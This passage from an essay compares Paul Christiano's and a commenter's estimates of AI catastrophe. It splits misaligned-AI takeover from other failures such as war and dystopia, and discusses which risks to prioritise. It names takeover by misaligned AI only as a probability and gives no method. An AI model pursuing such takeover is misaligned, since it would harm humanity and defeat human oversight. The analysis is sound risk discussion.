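Christiano and the commenter were closer than they had seemed, as the commenter said, but they still weren't close. Even on a day when Christiano would have said 66%, his odds would have been about half those implied by the commenter's lowest figure, a difference that only just reaches our margin. On most days they disagreed about how likely we are to ruin the future.

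That disagreement may have little to do with alignment. More than half of Christiano's 46% comes from something other than takeover, and the commenter didn't give a similar breakdown of the 80% to 90%. Suppose the total is 85%. If the commenter would put 65% on takeover and 20% on everything else, they are far more worried about takeover than Christiano is. If they would put 22% on takeover and 63% on everything else, they agree with Christiano about the risk of takeover, and the whole gap comes from bad decisions, dystopias, war and other failures that can happen even with aligned AI.

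The second division would be especially interesting, because the commenter would clearly rank the other dangers above takeover, but we shouldn't assume it just because it's interesting. Even equal figures for takeover wouldn't show that the two shared a *d*.

The commenters also discussed what to prioritise. Another reader was surprised that Christiano put the risk of humanity going crazy after getting AI roughly on a par with takeover, and suggested that working on it might be a great opportunity because so few people did. The reply was that this danger would probably be considerably harder to influence, and would come later, when people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them. Someone who accepted that reply could think the danger more likely than takeover and still work on takeover first. Christiano said that whether the chance of everyone literally dying was 10%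 or 90% made little difference to his priorities, since he already expected a world where AI cared little about people to be pretty bad for them.

Christiano and this commenter had different views of the total risk, but we can't tell whether they had different views of alignment. To find out, we would ask them both to set aside risks that don't depend on misaligned AI and estimate how likely powerful AI is to end up misaligned, given the effort they expect. If their answers were within a factor of two in odds, they would share a *d* despite their very different totals.
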